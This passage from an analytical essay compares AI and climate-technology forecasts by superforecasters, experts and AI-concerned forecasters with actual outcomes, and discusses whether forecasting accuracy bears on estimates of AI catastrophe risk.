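Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both fields, the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, which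 made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their greater accuracy about AI may therefore partly reflect enthusiasm for their own field as well as knowledge.

Across all resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. This is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which such rules predict well. Grace and colleagues had cited a similar result in 2017 from a long study in which political experts did worse than crude extrapolation.

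*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an earlier test with the same result. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared AI benchmark forecasts with outcomes between 2021 and 2023 and found that AI experts and superforecasters had both underestimated progress. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

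One might expect people who are very worried about AI to err the other way. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the forecasts of 421 such people, whom the website AI Digest recruited mostly through social media and its newsletter. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

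The forecasters' median predictions for the end of 2025 were fairly accurate. They expected a top score of 40 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, and the best result was 40.7 percent. They predicted 88 percent on a software benchmark, where the actual result was 80.9 percent, and 62 percent on a cybersecurity benchmark, where it was 82 percent. Their largest error was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to be $16 billion but which reached $30.4 billion. Only 58 percent of the revenue ranges they gave with 80 percent confidence contained the true figure, so their revenue forecasts were overconfident as well as too low.

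The same people gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and it did. This question is closer to one about catastrophe than a question about a mathematics score is. But the rating is OpenAI's judgement of what its models could help people do, and it could change without an attack.

### Early results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

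In August and September 2025, LEAP asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems, only one of which had been solved. The median expert gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040.

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines of code, and independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checking programs.

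A single event with a forecast probability of 10 percent wouldn't prove the forecasters wrong, but two separate problems were solved within about fifteen months of the survey. Superforecasters and the public had given probabilities similar to the experts'. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that, a week before that proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

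Some forecasts were low because panelists took the question to be about winning the prize, when it asked about solving a problem. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, so many sceptical panelists thought 2027 or 2030 almost impossible. More optimistic panelists often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company would solve one of the problems within a year or a year and a half. Sceptics ignored or dismissed such statements from companies. OpenAI, a rival, solved that problem about two months after the year and a half had passed.

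Panelists may also have been too cautious about software. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked them how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed on 11 May, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes, so more than four-fifths of the increase the experts expected by December had already happened.

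### Whether accurate forecasters see more or less risk

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between tournament participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. If the most accurate forecasters had given much lower probabilities of catastrophe than everyone else, there would be some reason to think the high estimates were biased.

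A weak relationship could still exist, because a true correlation of 0.1 would usually go undetected even with all 169 participants. The accuracy scores also combined AI with bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy, so they are a poor measure of how well someone understands AI.

On the four AI questions alone, the experts did better, and the tournament's AI experts had also given the higher estimates of AI risk. If the four outcomes were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But all four reflect the same rapid improvement in AI, so a ratio closer to 2.5, the ratio of the two groups' averages, is more reasonable. Even this lower ratio supports only the experts' view of how fast AI would improve. In the 2025 survey, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark results slightly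 less accurately than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is an even slower way to find out who is right. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, another gives 10 percent, and a reader initially thinks each is equally likely to be right. If no catastrophe happens by then, the probability that the first forecaster is right rises from 50 percent to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90), or 52 percent.

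Forecasting a benchmark also takes different skills from forecasting an AI catastrophe. Someone can forecast a benchmark well by extending a trend, but there is no trend in AI catastrophes to extend. Two forecasters can agree on every benchmark score up to 2030 and still disagree about whether people will be able to control the systems that achieve those scores.

The superforecasters' reputation doesn't show whose estimates are right either. The best-known evidence that they outperform specialists comes from a comparison that used a different method to combine each group's forecasts, which may have favoured the superforecasters. Some other forecasters with strong records give AI a much higher chance of causing a catastrophe than the tournament's superforecasters did.

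Track records are still useful. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites research showing that superforecasters remained accurate over several years of geopolitical questions, so their success wasn't just luck. Accuracy scores also give a reason to put less trust in the extinction estimates of the educated members of the public who took part alongside the tournament, because they scored 1.82 standard deviations below its median participant.

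The risk also depends on how fast AI progresses, and forecasters can check their predictions of that speed. LEAP's median estimates of the risk by 2100 are 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Ignoring moderate progress, a forecaster who accepts these medians and raises her probability of rapid progress from 10 to 50 percent should raise her overall risk estimate from 2.8 to 6 percent. A forecaster who badly underestimated AI progress therefore needs a reason to leave her risk estimate unchanged, such as a belief that the new systems are easier to control than she expected.

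The tournament's next large set of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. The institute can also test then whether people who forecast well over eight years hold different views about extinction from those who did well over two or three.
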